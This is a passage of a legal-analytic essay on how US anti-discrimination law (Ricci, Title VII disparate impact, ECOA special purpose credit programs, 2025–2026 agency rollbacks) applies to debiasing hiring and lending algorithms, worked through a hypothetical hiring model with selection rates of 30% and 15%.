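*Race-Aware Algorithms* reads *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about firefighters who had relied on an announced procedure. The majority traced the injury partly to the firefighters' "high, and justified, expectations", and it described the consultant's extra surveys of minority firefighters with apparent approval. Future applicants have no right to be judged by last year's method, so on this reading an employer may change a test for the next round even if its motive is to reduce a racial gap. *Race-Aware Algorithms* cites *Duffy v. Wolle* in support. The employer in that case advertised a job nationally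 to attract a more diverse field and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit rejected a claim by a man who had wanted the job, holding that having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants is not a harm the law recognises.

On the broad reading, New Haven discriminated because its reason for acting was the racial results, and the candidates' expectations only made the injury worse. An employer that redesigns a test to change the racial results acts for the same reason, only sooner. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, argued that a private employer that sets no quota but intentionally designs its hiring practices to reach the same result still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a similar view.

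The passage on design is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of this argument, because an employer can hardly check whether a test is fair to every group without thinking about groups. But the passage is about fair opportunity, so someone who favours the broad reading can accept it and still object to a test that an employer designs to produce a particular pass rate. Discarding biased ratings before training a model fits either reading, but adjusting the model until B reaches 27% is safe only under the narrow reading.

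*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), decided ten years before *Ricci*, is closer to how developers choose between models. Nassau County, New York, had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police exam with less disparate impact than its earlier ones. It gave a 25-part exam to more than 25,000 applicants. Experts compared how well different combinations of parts predicted job performance and how they affected minority candidates, and recommended counting only nine parts. The Second Circuit rejected a challenge by unsuccessful candidates. It reasoned that the county had not adjusted anyone's result by race, because it scored everyone in the same way, and that wanting to reduce the disparity did not amount to wanting to harm other applicants.

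It is unclear whether all of *Hayden* is still good law after *Ricci*. The county chose the nine parts after people had taken the exam, and New Haven would apparently have broken the law by changing its weights at that stage. Unlike the county, though, New Haven had fixed its weights in advance in a union contract, so candidates knew what would count. The Second Circuit has continued to read *Ricci* narrowly. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), it rejected a claim by a white officer who had done well on a promotion exam that the city later replaced. The court reasoned that Buffalo had overhauled its procedure in general rather than rejecting one set of results.

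A company that compares models on last year's applicants is in a better position than Nassau County, because it has already decided those applicants' cases and the comparison doesn't affect whether any of them gets an interview. If it instead runs several models on the current applicants and picks the one with the best results by race, its position is closer to New Haven's, even though no applicant studied for the model.

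### Loans for a disadvantaged group

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has allowed special purpose credit programs, which may limit loans to a particular class of people. This express statutory exception for lenders is the closest US counterpart to a Canadian special program. It covers programs authorised by law for economically disadvantaged people, programs run by nonprofits, and programs that for-profit lenders offer to meet "special social needs".

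Suppose a bank normally requires a credit score of 660 but wants to lend to members of B who score at least 620. Under the old regulations, it could do so if it had a written plan identifying whom the program would help and how. It also had to show that, under its usual standards, B's members would probably not get such loans or would get them on worse terms. A Canadian company needs similar evidence, but the US exception covers only credit. The exception also protects the program only from claims under the Act itself, so someone could still sue under section 1981 or, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. Canadian human rights statutes protect a special program against any discrimination claim under the same statute, whether the claim concerns jobs, housing or services.

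The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulations, has closed most of the exception to for-profit lenders. Under a rule it proposed in November 2025 and adopted in April 2026, their programs may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only if the lender has evidence for each borrower that, without the program, that characteristic would have prevented the borrower from getting the loan. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and left the requirements for nonprofit and legally authorised programs unchanged.

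The Bureau reasoned that the Act already forbids lenders to refuse credit because of race or sex, so nobody needs a special program to overcome such a refusal. Consumer advocates objected that lenders would have to declare that they would otherwise break the law, and that no lender would make that declaration. The Bureau's reasoning also seems too broad, because it implies that race-based programs were pointless from the day Congress passed the exception. In the Bureau's favour, the exception doesn't mention race, and it protects a for-profit program only if the program meets "standards prescribed in regulations by the Bureau". A court will have to decide whether the power to set standards allows the Bureau to rule out the programs' main use.

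Advocates also argued that *SFFA* was irrelevant because a private loan is not government action. They are right about the Constitution, but a private lender must still comply with section 1981.

Regulators have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement. *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cancelled its guidance on special purpose credit programs in June. According to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (2026), seven agencies, including the Bureau and the Justice Department, withdrew a 2022 statement on the programs on 25 August and told creditors not to rely on it. The Federal Reserve withdrew from the statement separately (Cooley, *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*). *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) found that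 some banks had already ended their programs by then.

Two lawsuits challenge the Bureau's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in the spring, arguing among other things that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau didn't respond properly to public comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community group filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

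For now, a bank may still encourage members of B to apply, because under the new rule, inviting one group to apply does not unlawfully discourage the others. The bank could also offer the 620 threshold to everyone in certain neighbourhoods or below a certain income, and several lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that such programs remain lawful. But the Bureau's new official interpretation, quoted by NCLC, treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if it functions as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected ground. A bank therefore has a good defence if it lowers the threshold in all low-income areas, but not if it first looks up where B's members live and then draws the areas around them.

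## Does disparate-impact law require firms to correct their models?

The gap between selection rates of 30% and 15% can itself be unlawful, so a company that leaves its hiring model alone also takes a legal risk. But no federal statute requires private firms to equalise selection rates, or even to look for a fairer model. Title VII makes employers liable for disparities they can't justify or could have avoided, and leaves them to work out how to comply. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this rule since 2025, but workers can still sue under it.

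### The three-step test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the employer because it read Title VII as forbidding neutral requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for a group and have no business justification.

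Congress wrote a three-step version of this rule into Title VII in 1991. First, the worker must show that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

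Applicants from B could point to the screening model as the particular practice and to the two selection rates as its effect. The company could reply that people with higher scores do the job better. It would need a fair measure of performance to prove this, because ratings from managers who marked down B's members would match the scores of a model trained on similar ratings. If the company proved its claim, B's applicants would have to come up with another model.

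The 1991 Act partly reversed *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough unless the workers identified the practice that caused it. It also required the workers to persuade the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress moved that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a practice. It also restored the law on alternative employment practices "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove*, without explaining what that law was.

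### What does a ratio of 0.5 prove?

The 0.8 threshold for impact ratios, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing, through an accepted type of study, that it is related to the job.

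The company's ratio of 0.5 is well below the 0.8 threshold. With 270 interviews, it would reach 0.8 by interviewing 225 people from A (28.1%) and 45 from B (22.5%). That is 15 more interviews for B than under the original model, while equal rates would require 24 more.

The ratio does not account for sample size. A smaller company that interviewed 24 of 80 applicants from A and 3 of 20 from B would also have a ratio of 0.5, but that gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants, the same gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance. Even a significant gap satisfies only the first step of a disparate-impact claim by B's applicants.

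The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and said that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Rescission wouldn't remove the first step of the test, because the 1991 Act itself requires a disparate impact and doesn't mention four-fifths or any other threshold.

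### The argument for a duty to search

Under the three-step test, rejected applicants seem to need a better model than the company's, although they have neither its data nor its engineers. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the company should have to search for a less discriminatory model before it uses one with a disparate impact.

Their argument starts from model multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that make different predictions about particular people, which *Race-Aware Algorithms* also relies on. They think almost every prediction problem has such models, and they count two as equivalent if their performance on test data differs by no more than a small amount, ε, that suits the context. The differences in individual predictions can add up across a group to produce different selection rates.

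In the hiring example, suppose 240 of group A's 800 applicants and 30 of group B's 200 would do the job well. The table compares the original model with an alternative that interviews 27% of each group.

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews for A (suitable people among them) | 240 (160) | 216 (152) |
| Interviews for B (suitable people among them) | 30 (10) | 54 (18) |
| Suitable people interviewed | 170 | 170 |
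| Unsuitable people interviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable people missed | 100 | 100 |

Each model is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 applicants, so both are 80% accurate, and the company interviews the same number of suitable people with either one. If its engineers had compared models only by accuracy, they would have had no reason to choose the second.

Black and colleagues invented those numbers, but they also give a real example. Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the article, they report that the monitor found models with a smaller disparity and comparable performance, although the monitor explored only part of the development process. They accept that a search won't always find a large improvement. A very accurate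 model has few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and searching costs money.

The legal part of the argument relies on the word "necessity". Black and colleagues think it makes little sense to call a model necessary if the company could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity through reasonable effort. Soon after *Griggs*, some courts did require employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described proving an alternative as the workers' task, but it didn't expressly reject the earlier approach. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer that validates a test should also make a reasonable search for alternatives.

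This is a plausible reading of an obscure statute, but the 1991 Act puts alternatives in a separate provision and requires the worker to demonstrate them. Black and colleagues acknowledge that no court had yet considered the duty they propose. The duty's clearest official support is in guidelines that the EEOC now wants to withdraw.

Another objection, based on *SFFA*, is that a firm can't look for a model with a smaller racial gap without considering race. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* had already answered a similar objection by distinguishing race-aware design from decisions about individuals. A firm that compares models by race still applies the chosen model to everyone in the same way, whereas Harvard's admissions readers could count race in a particular applicant's favour. This distinction is a good answer to *SFFA*, but a weaker one to the Office of Legal Counsel, which objects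 to the firm's purpose.

### How much can a search achieve?

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out the limits of multiplicity. In any population, each group's size and its share of suitable people limit the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity.

In the hiring example, a model that selects 216 people from A for interview must miss at least 24 of the 240 suitable ones. If it selects 54 from B, at least 24 of them must be unsuitable. A model with these equal rates therefore makes at least 48 mistakes and can be at most 95.2% accurate. The original model makes 200 mistakes, so a model with equal rates could still be more accurate. If the original made only 20, the company couldn't equalise the rates at 27% without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues find that a model with a smaller disparity exists in most reasonable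 settings. This is a weaker result than equality, but the third step requires only a smaller disparity.

Even when a better model exists, it may be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. But they argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice, because when they generated alternative models at random and tested them on real datasets, they sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without lowering performance. A company therefore can't excuse itself from searching just because finding the best possible model is intractable.

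Laufer and colleagues' objection to measuring alternatives on existing data is more damaging to plaintiffs. A rule could pick out last year's successful employees by matching their exact files, and select every one of this year's applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on last year's data and no disparity on this year's, but it would be useless for hiring. More realistic models can have the same fault if a plaintiff tunes them to data that everyone has already seen. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they held back, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data. The court also can't check the alternative's accuracy on the people the company rejected, because nobody knows how they would have performed. They conclude that courts must estimate how an alternative would perform in future, and should apply a standard of reasonableness that considers,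 among other things, whether the alternative is much more complex than the original.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, try to spare the plaintiff from building a rival model. They estimate a frontier, a curve showing the best performance that models of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. If the company's model is far from the curve, better models probably exist. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula to their results, and uses it to predict the curve for models as large as the company's.

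The method is inexpensive, but the plaintiff still needs a sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the company used, all of which the company would have to supply. The experiments used synthetic data and a single fairness measure, demographic parity. The test under Title VII is also whether the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice, and a curve is not a practice an employer can adopt. The evidence would be more useful if a court accepted Black and colleagues' duty to search, because the evidence could show that a reasonable search would probably have succeeded.

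### A correction agreed with the government

Meta, which owns Facebook, had to correct a system already in use. Advertisers on Facebook choose whom an ad may reach, and Meta's software decides which of those people see it. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of delivering housing ads in a discriminatory way, and the two settled. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler 2026) cites the department's description of the suit as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. (This is Yunsieg Kim, not the Kim who wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms*.) Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and had to change how it delivered the ads.

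Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System in January 2023. After enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares the sex and estimated race of that audience with those of everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. It then adjusts the ad's bids in Meta's auctions to bring the two closer together, and keeps measuring as the ad runs. Meta estimates race from surnames and census data and works with group totals. According to the Justice Department's January 2023 announcement, Meta had until the end of that year to reduce the difference to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and for estimated race in 81%.

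Imana, Shen, Heidemann and Korolova tested the system with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for measuring views rather than individuals reached, and for allowing Meta to reduce a disparity by showing an ad to fewer people overall. Any rule that mentions only the gap between groups allows this. Under such a rule, the hiring company could reach an impact ratio of 1 by cutting A's interviews from 240 to 120 without giving B any more.

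The settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026. After that, Meta would need another reason to keep the system running, such as the risk of a private lawsuit.

### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

A new government suit on this theory is now unlikely. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also directed them to reconsider existing cases and consent decrees, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so the order's practical effect differs between fields.

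The change is greatest for organisations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the statute that applied to Harvard. Private plaintiffs already could not sue for disparate impact under Title VI after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies. If a local service funded by the Justice Department uses a model with an unjustified racial gap, neither the department nor the people affected can now use those regulations to challenge it.

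In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed a disparate-impact test that had been in its regulations since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule, in force since July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for such a test, and the Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in June. By then the Bureau had told Congress that it was looking only for intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the rule, among other things, in court. Consumer Finance Monitor lists the companies BLDS and SolasAI among its fellow plaintiffs. At least one company in the suit helps lenders find and reduce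 bias in their models, so it has a commercial reason to want the old test back.

Housing law is harder for an agency to change because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The housing department (HUD) has said it will prioritise intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, and in January 2026 it proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. But Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies because they can still be liable under the courts' decisions. Because the Act also covers mortgages, a bank's mortgage model is still open to a disparate-impact claim. Someone challenging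 the bank's credit-card model would first have to persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the credit statute.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact test for employment into statute, but the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In October 2026, the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

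The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion on Title VII would make all three steps harder for workers. They would have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer would then need to show only that the practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Finally, workers would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. Black and colleagues read the older cases as allowing alternatives that cost the employer something or work slightly less well.

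Under the opinion's version, the company could probably defend its model just by showing that the scores had some plausible connection to the job. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't end private or state-law claims. An employer that stops checking its model because it no longer expects EEOC enforcement could still lose a lawsuit brought by job applicants.

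### A private suit over screening software

Applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley did in *Mobley v. Workday*. He had applied without success for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many employers use to screen candidates. Some rejections came outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over under the federal age discrimination statute.

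Kim and Eisler contrast *Mobley* with *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which women tried to combine 1.5 million claims. Wal-Mart had let thousands of local managers use their own judgement, and the Supreme Court found no common practice linking their decisions. In *Mobley*, the court described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy".

They conclude that disparate-impact law works better for decisions made by algorithms than for decisions made by people. A model applies one set of criteria to everyone, and an expert can run it again with a feature removed and measure the difference, which is impossible with a manager's judgement. Opacity matters less than critics fear, because the first step of the legal test depends only on results, and a company that can't explain its model will find it harder to prove that the model is necessary.

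Much of this is convincing for a single fixed model like the one in the hiring example. But Kim and Eisler go too far when they call an algorithm always consistent, since vendors update their models and employers may configure the same product differently. A plaintiff may then have to show that two employers used the same practice. The preliminary ruling in *Mobley* also didn't decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

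### Does the law push firms into racial balancing?

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact liability leads employers to discriminate to avoid being sued. It argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that wants to be safe has to watch its racial figures and adjust them. In its view, the government thereby causes discrimination that the Constitution would forbid it to practise itself. The Supreme Court similarly feared in *Wards Cove* that liability based on raw statistics would leave many employers with quotas as their only practicable option.

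The hiring example shows why this worry is reasonable. A proper validation study takes time and expertise, and it might fail. Moving 15 interviews from A to B takes almost no effort and raises the ratio to 0.8. A manager who considers only the four-fifths rule will be tempted to do that, even if the original scores were sound.

But Title VII doesn't require the company to move those interviews. An employer with a job-related test and no equally good alternative may keep it, whatever the ratio. The opinion's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the city couldn't show it was likely to be liable, and takes this as proof that even a mistaken fear of liability pushes employers to act on race. But one city's mistake doesn't show how employers usually behave, and the interviews with lenders in *The Fair Lending Model* suggest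 the opposite. Those lenders avoided the more effective corrections because they feared claims of disparate treatment.

A clearer rule about what counts as justification would reduce the temptation to balance while keeping the test. The opinion does give employers more certainty, but mainly because almost any plausible justification would be enough. That standard would protect the company even if a slightly different search would have found the fairer, equally accurate model in the table above.

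Employers now have reason to worry about testing their models. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing them. A company that finds a ratio of 0.5 and does nothing has created evidence that B's applicants can use against it, but acting on the finding may create evidence for A's applicants.

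Banks and colleagues think the danger will outlast the current administration because it comes from the Supreme Court's reasoning. They describe an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and either retrains it on reweighted data, in which some records count for more than others, or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. A court could treat either change as discrimination under *Ricci*, though they accept that *Ricci* may have a narrower meaning. They also suggest that the Court could read disparate-impact provisions in other statutes as requiring something close to proof of intent, as it did with the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*. That would defeat most claims about models like the company's, whose builders never meant to exclude anyone.

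They also raise a problem that friendlier courts would not solve. *Griggs* concerned requirements that were both unfair and useless, so removing them could help the employer as well as the applicants. A very accurate model may instead detect real differences that past discrimination caused between groups. The fewer mistakes a model makes, the less room there is for an equally accurate alternative. The company whose model made 20 mistakes would have a good defence at both the second and third steps, even though B's selection rate would still be half of A's.

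### Who has the evidence?

Kim and Eisler think the more immediate obstacle is that most people never find out they have anything to challenge. A rejected applicant sees only their own result and may not know that a model scored them. Kim and Eisler therefore propose that regulators have a right to see the overall results of a company's model, and that employers, lenders and landlords report outcomes by group.

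They model the reporting duty on the EEO-1, the annual workforce report that the EEOC proposed to abolish in July. Seyfarth reports that the commissioners voted two to one for the proposal. Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as evidence for disparate-impact claims, and the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, cited the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion in reply. Even the existing reports wouldn't reveal the company's gap, because they cover employees but not rejected applicants.

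Kim and Eisler also want the law to let testers send fictitious applications to screening systems, as civil rights groups have long sent people to test landlords. This would work well for a model that reacts to names, but less well for the hiring model, which ignores names and favours A through postal codes. To find the gap between A and B, testers would also have to vary the addresses, and they would need to know where each group's members live.

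## Which debiasing methods are lawful in the United States?

A company that finds an impact ratio of 0.5 in its hiring model can correct it in several ways, some with far more legal risk than others. For each method, a court would have to decide whether the company treated any applicant differently because of their group. To do that, the court would have to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and scholars disagree about what to compare.

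Courts had not ruled on a debiased model when Pauline Kim wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms* in 2022, and in 2026 Banks and colleagues could still only predict how a court might treat one. Scholars have therefore argued from cases about exams, admissions and public contracts. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) concludes that an employer who adds a race-aware fairness constraint has probably committed disparate treatment unless it can justify the constraint. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) reach a similar conclusion about governments under the Constitution. Bent, Ho and Xiang all look for a justification in affirmative action law. Kim thinks many corrections don't need one because they aren't discrimination.

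### Better data and a better target

Correcting faulty data carries the least legal risk. Kim describes research on software that chose which restaurants food inspectors should visit. When the software relied on customers' complaints and online reviews, it disproportionately burdened Asian restaurants, because the reviews reflected stereotypes about cleanliness. If a city stops using the reviews, other restaurants may get more inspections. But the city applies the same rule to every restaurant, and no restaurant is entitled to benefit from customers' prejudice against a competitor.

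Some changes to data go further and alter accurate records. A developer might relabel some of B's unsuccessful past employees as successful, or adjust each group's figures until no feature reveals a person's group. Bent notes that this kind of adjustment looks somewhat like the race-norming that section 703(l) forbids for employment tests. Unlike a company that discards a biased rating, a company that relabels accurate records cannot say that it was correcting an error, only that it wanted a different result.

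Changing what a model predicts (its target) is nearly as safe legally as correcting an error. The standard example is a health-care tool that used spending as a stand-in for illness, an error Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) exposed by checking patients' biological markers. The tool chose some white patients over sicker Black patients because the white patients' care cost more. If a hospital switches the target to chronic conditions, some of those white patients lose extra help and could object that the old model would have chosen them. But the new target applies to everyone, and the hospital can defend it without mentioning race because the tool's purpose was to find sick people.

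The hiring company might similarly change its model's target if it had trained the model to predict how long people stay in a job. If B's members tend to leave early because managers pass them over for promotion, a measure of their work would be a better target than length of service. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to racial purposes would still apply, though, and a company that tries 30 targets and adopts the one that advances the most members of B will find it hard to claim that it only wanted a better measure of performance.

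### Dropping features

A company can also remove a feature that widens the gap. Suppose the hiring company drops the postal code because an applicant's address has nothing to do with the job, and nothing else in the model differs between the groups. It would then interview about 27% of each group. Separate cut-offs produce the same totals, but the company is in a much better legal position when it removes the postal code, because nobody's group affects their score. The applicants who lose an advantage live in the west of the city, and they include 40 members of B.

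Kim thinks a company can lawfully drop a feature partly because of its racial effect if the feature is also irrelevant or unfair. For example, a hiring model could drop irrelevant high school activities, and a model that predicts reoffending could drop relatives' involvement with the criminal justice system, which the person being assessed can't control.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a more technical test. When two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the developer should use the one whose features together are the weaker proxy for a protected ground. In one example, a bank predicts defaults from whether customers have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the other two features no longer help predict defaults, which shows they were only signs of divorce.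 Under Fagan's test, the bank should instead use features unrelated to marital status if they predict defaults equally well. Fagan would treat a near-perfect proxy like the protected ground itself, whatever the developer intended.

This test would let the company justify dropping postal codes without mentioning racial balance. But it gives less guidance when dropping a feature makes the model less accurate, which is when companies most need it. The test also draws partly on the disparate-impact rules for credit that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed in 2026.

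### A penalty used only in training

Demographic parity is the condition

P(interview | A) = P(interview | B),

where P(interview | A) is the probability that a member of A gets an interview. A developer can move a model towards parity by training it to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × |s_A − s_B|.

In this formula, n is the number of past employees in the training data, xᵢ is employee i's features, yᵢ is how well they did the job, and f(xᵢ) is the model's score for them. The function ℓ measures how wrong that score is, and the formula averages it over all n employees. The penalty uses the two groups' average scores, s_A and s_B, because selection rates change only when someone crosses the cut-off, which makes them awkward to minimise directly. A larger λ gives more weight to equality between the groups. The finished model still doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

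Suppose the company raises λ until the retrained model selects 28% of A and 23% of B for interviews. Retraining changes everyone's scores, so some people in each group gain an interview and others lose one. The table is based on a plausible assumption about how many people gain or lose one.

| | Original model | Retrained with a penalty | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews for A | 240 (30%) | 224 (28%) | 216 (27%) |
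| Interviews for B | 30 (15%) | 46 (23%) | 54 (27%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Members of A who lose an interview | – | 40 | 24 |
| Members of A who gain one | – | 24 | 0 |
| Members of B who lose an interview | – | 4 | 0 |
| Members of B who gain one | – | 20 | 24 |

A loses more interviews overall with separate cut-offs, but more individuals lose interviews with retraining. With separate cut-offs, only members of A lose interviews. With retraining, four members of B also lose one and 24 members of A gain one, so it is harder for any of the 40 to show that they lost their interview because they belonged to A.

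Kim reports that some scholars see training-only methods as the ideal compromise, and that vendors of screening tools advertise them. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the compromise can be superficial. If the other features fully reveal people's groups, a powerful enough model can infer each person's group and in effect apply separate cut-offs. If they reveal groups only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

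They showed this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired solely on experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Women also had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates nearly succeeded by giving credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

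The effect was milder in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections, then trained models with and without a fairness constraint. Of the 43 people whom only the constrained model rejected, 5 were women whose other features resembled men's. The features in this dataset predicted sex poorly. With features that predict it better, a training-only method can come closer to using separate cut-offs for men and women. Developers also have an incentive to add features that predict group membership but not performance. A company that added hair length for this reason could hardly deny that it was selecting by sex.

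Kim considers the legal status of automated corrections quite uncertain. They are more vulnerable to legal challenge if they seem designed to produce proportional results regardless of anything else, and easier to defend if the developer can give substantive reasons for them, such as unreliable data. A penalty does not provide such reasons, because the developer knows that the penalty has reduced the gap but may not know which unfair feature of the old model it has removed.

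Bent describes the same process more favorably. An employer could try a race-neutral selection method, check the result against the four-fifths rule, reject the method if it fails, and try the next best one. Training with a constraint is similar, except that a computer repeats these steps very quickly. Bent accepts that people may compare the process, described this way, to a quota. A company that stops raising λ just after the ratio passes 0.8 would find that comparison hard to avoid.

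### Compared with which model?

Bent thinks a rejected applicant could prove causation by experiment. The applicant would obtain the company's program and data during a lawsuit, switch off the fairness constraint and run the program again. Anyone the program rejects with the constraint but accepts without it has strong evidence that they lost the interview because of the constraint. In the hiring example, 40 members of A would have this evidence. Bent finds the necessary intent in the company's instructions, because a person told the computer to pick good employees subject to a racial constraint.

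Kim replies that no single model is the correct baseline, so switching off the constraint doesn't show what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the company trains its ordinary model ten times on different samples, and an applicant from A gets an interview in six of them. With the penalty, the same applicant gets an interview in four. The penalty has lowered the applicant's chances, but four of the ten ordinary models would have rejected them too. Kim compares this to the wider advertising in *Duffy v. Wolle*, which was lawful although it lowered the plaintiff's chances.

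This argument is good for a company that includes the penalty in its first model, but weaker for the company in the example, which already had a finished model and a list of 270 people it would have interviewed. Uncertainty about the baseline may not help the company much under Title VII either. An applicant can win by showing that race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also mattered. The employer can then limit the remedies by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering race, but this is hard to prove if every version of the model produces a different result.

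Another comparison changes the applicant's group and keeps the model the same. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a test for causation that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The retrained model passes this test, since it would give an applicant from group A the same score if they belonged to group B and had the same features. The test also fits the wording of Title VII, which forbids discrimination because of "such individual's race". But Kim thinks it is the wrong test for algorithms, because people made the relevant decision when they designed the model.

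*Ricci* also suggests that passing this test isn't enough. Changing one New Haven firefighter's race would not have got him promoted, because the city discarded everyone's results, but the Supreme Court still found disparate treatment. A company that retrains its model because of the pattern in its interviews can argue that it changed the process before using it on new applicants, but it can't rely only on the model not knowing their race.

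### Group membership as an input

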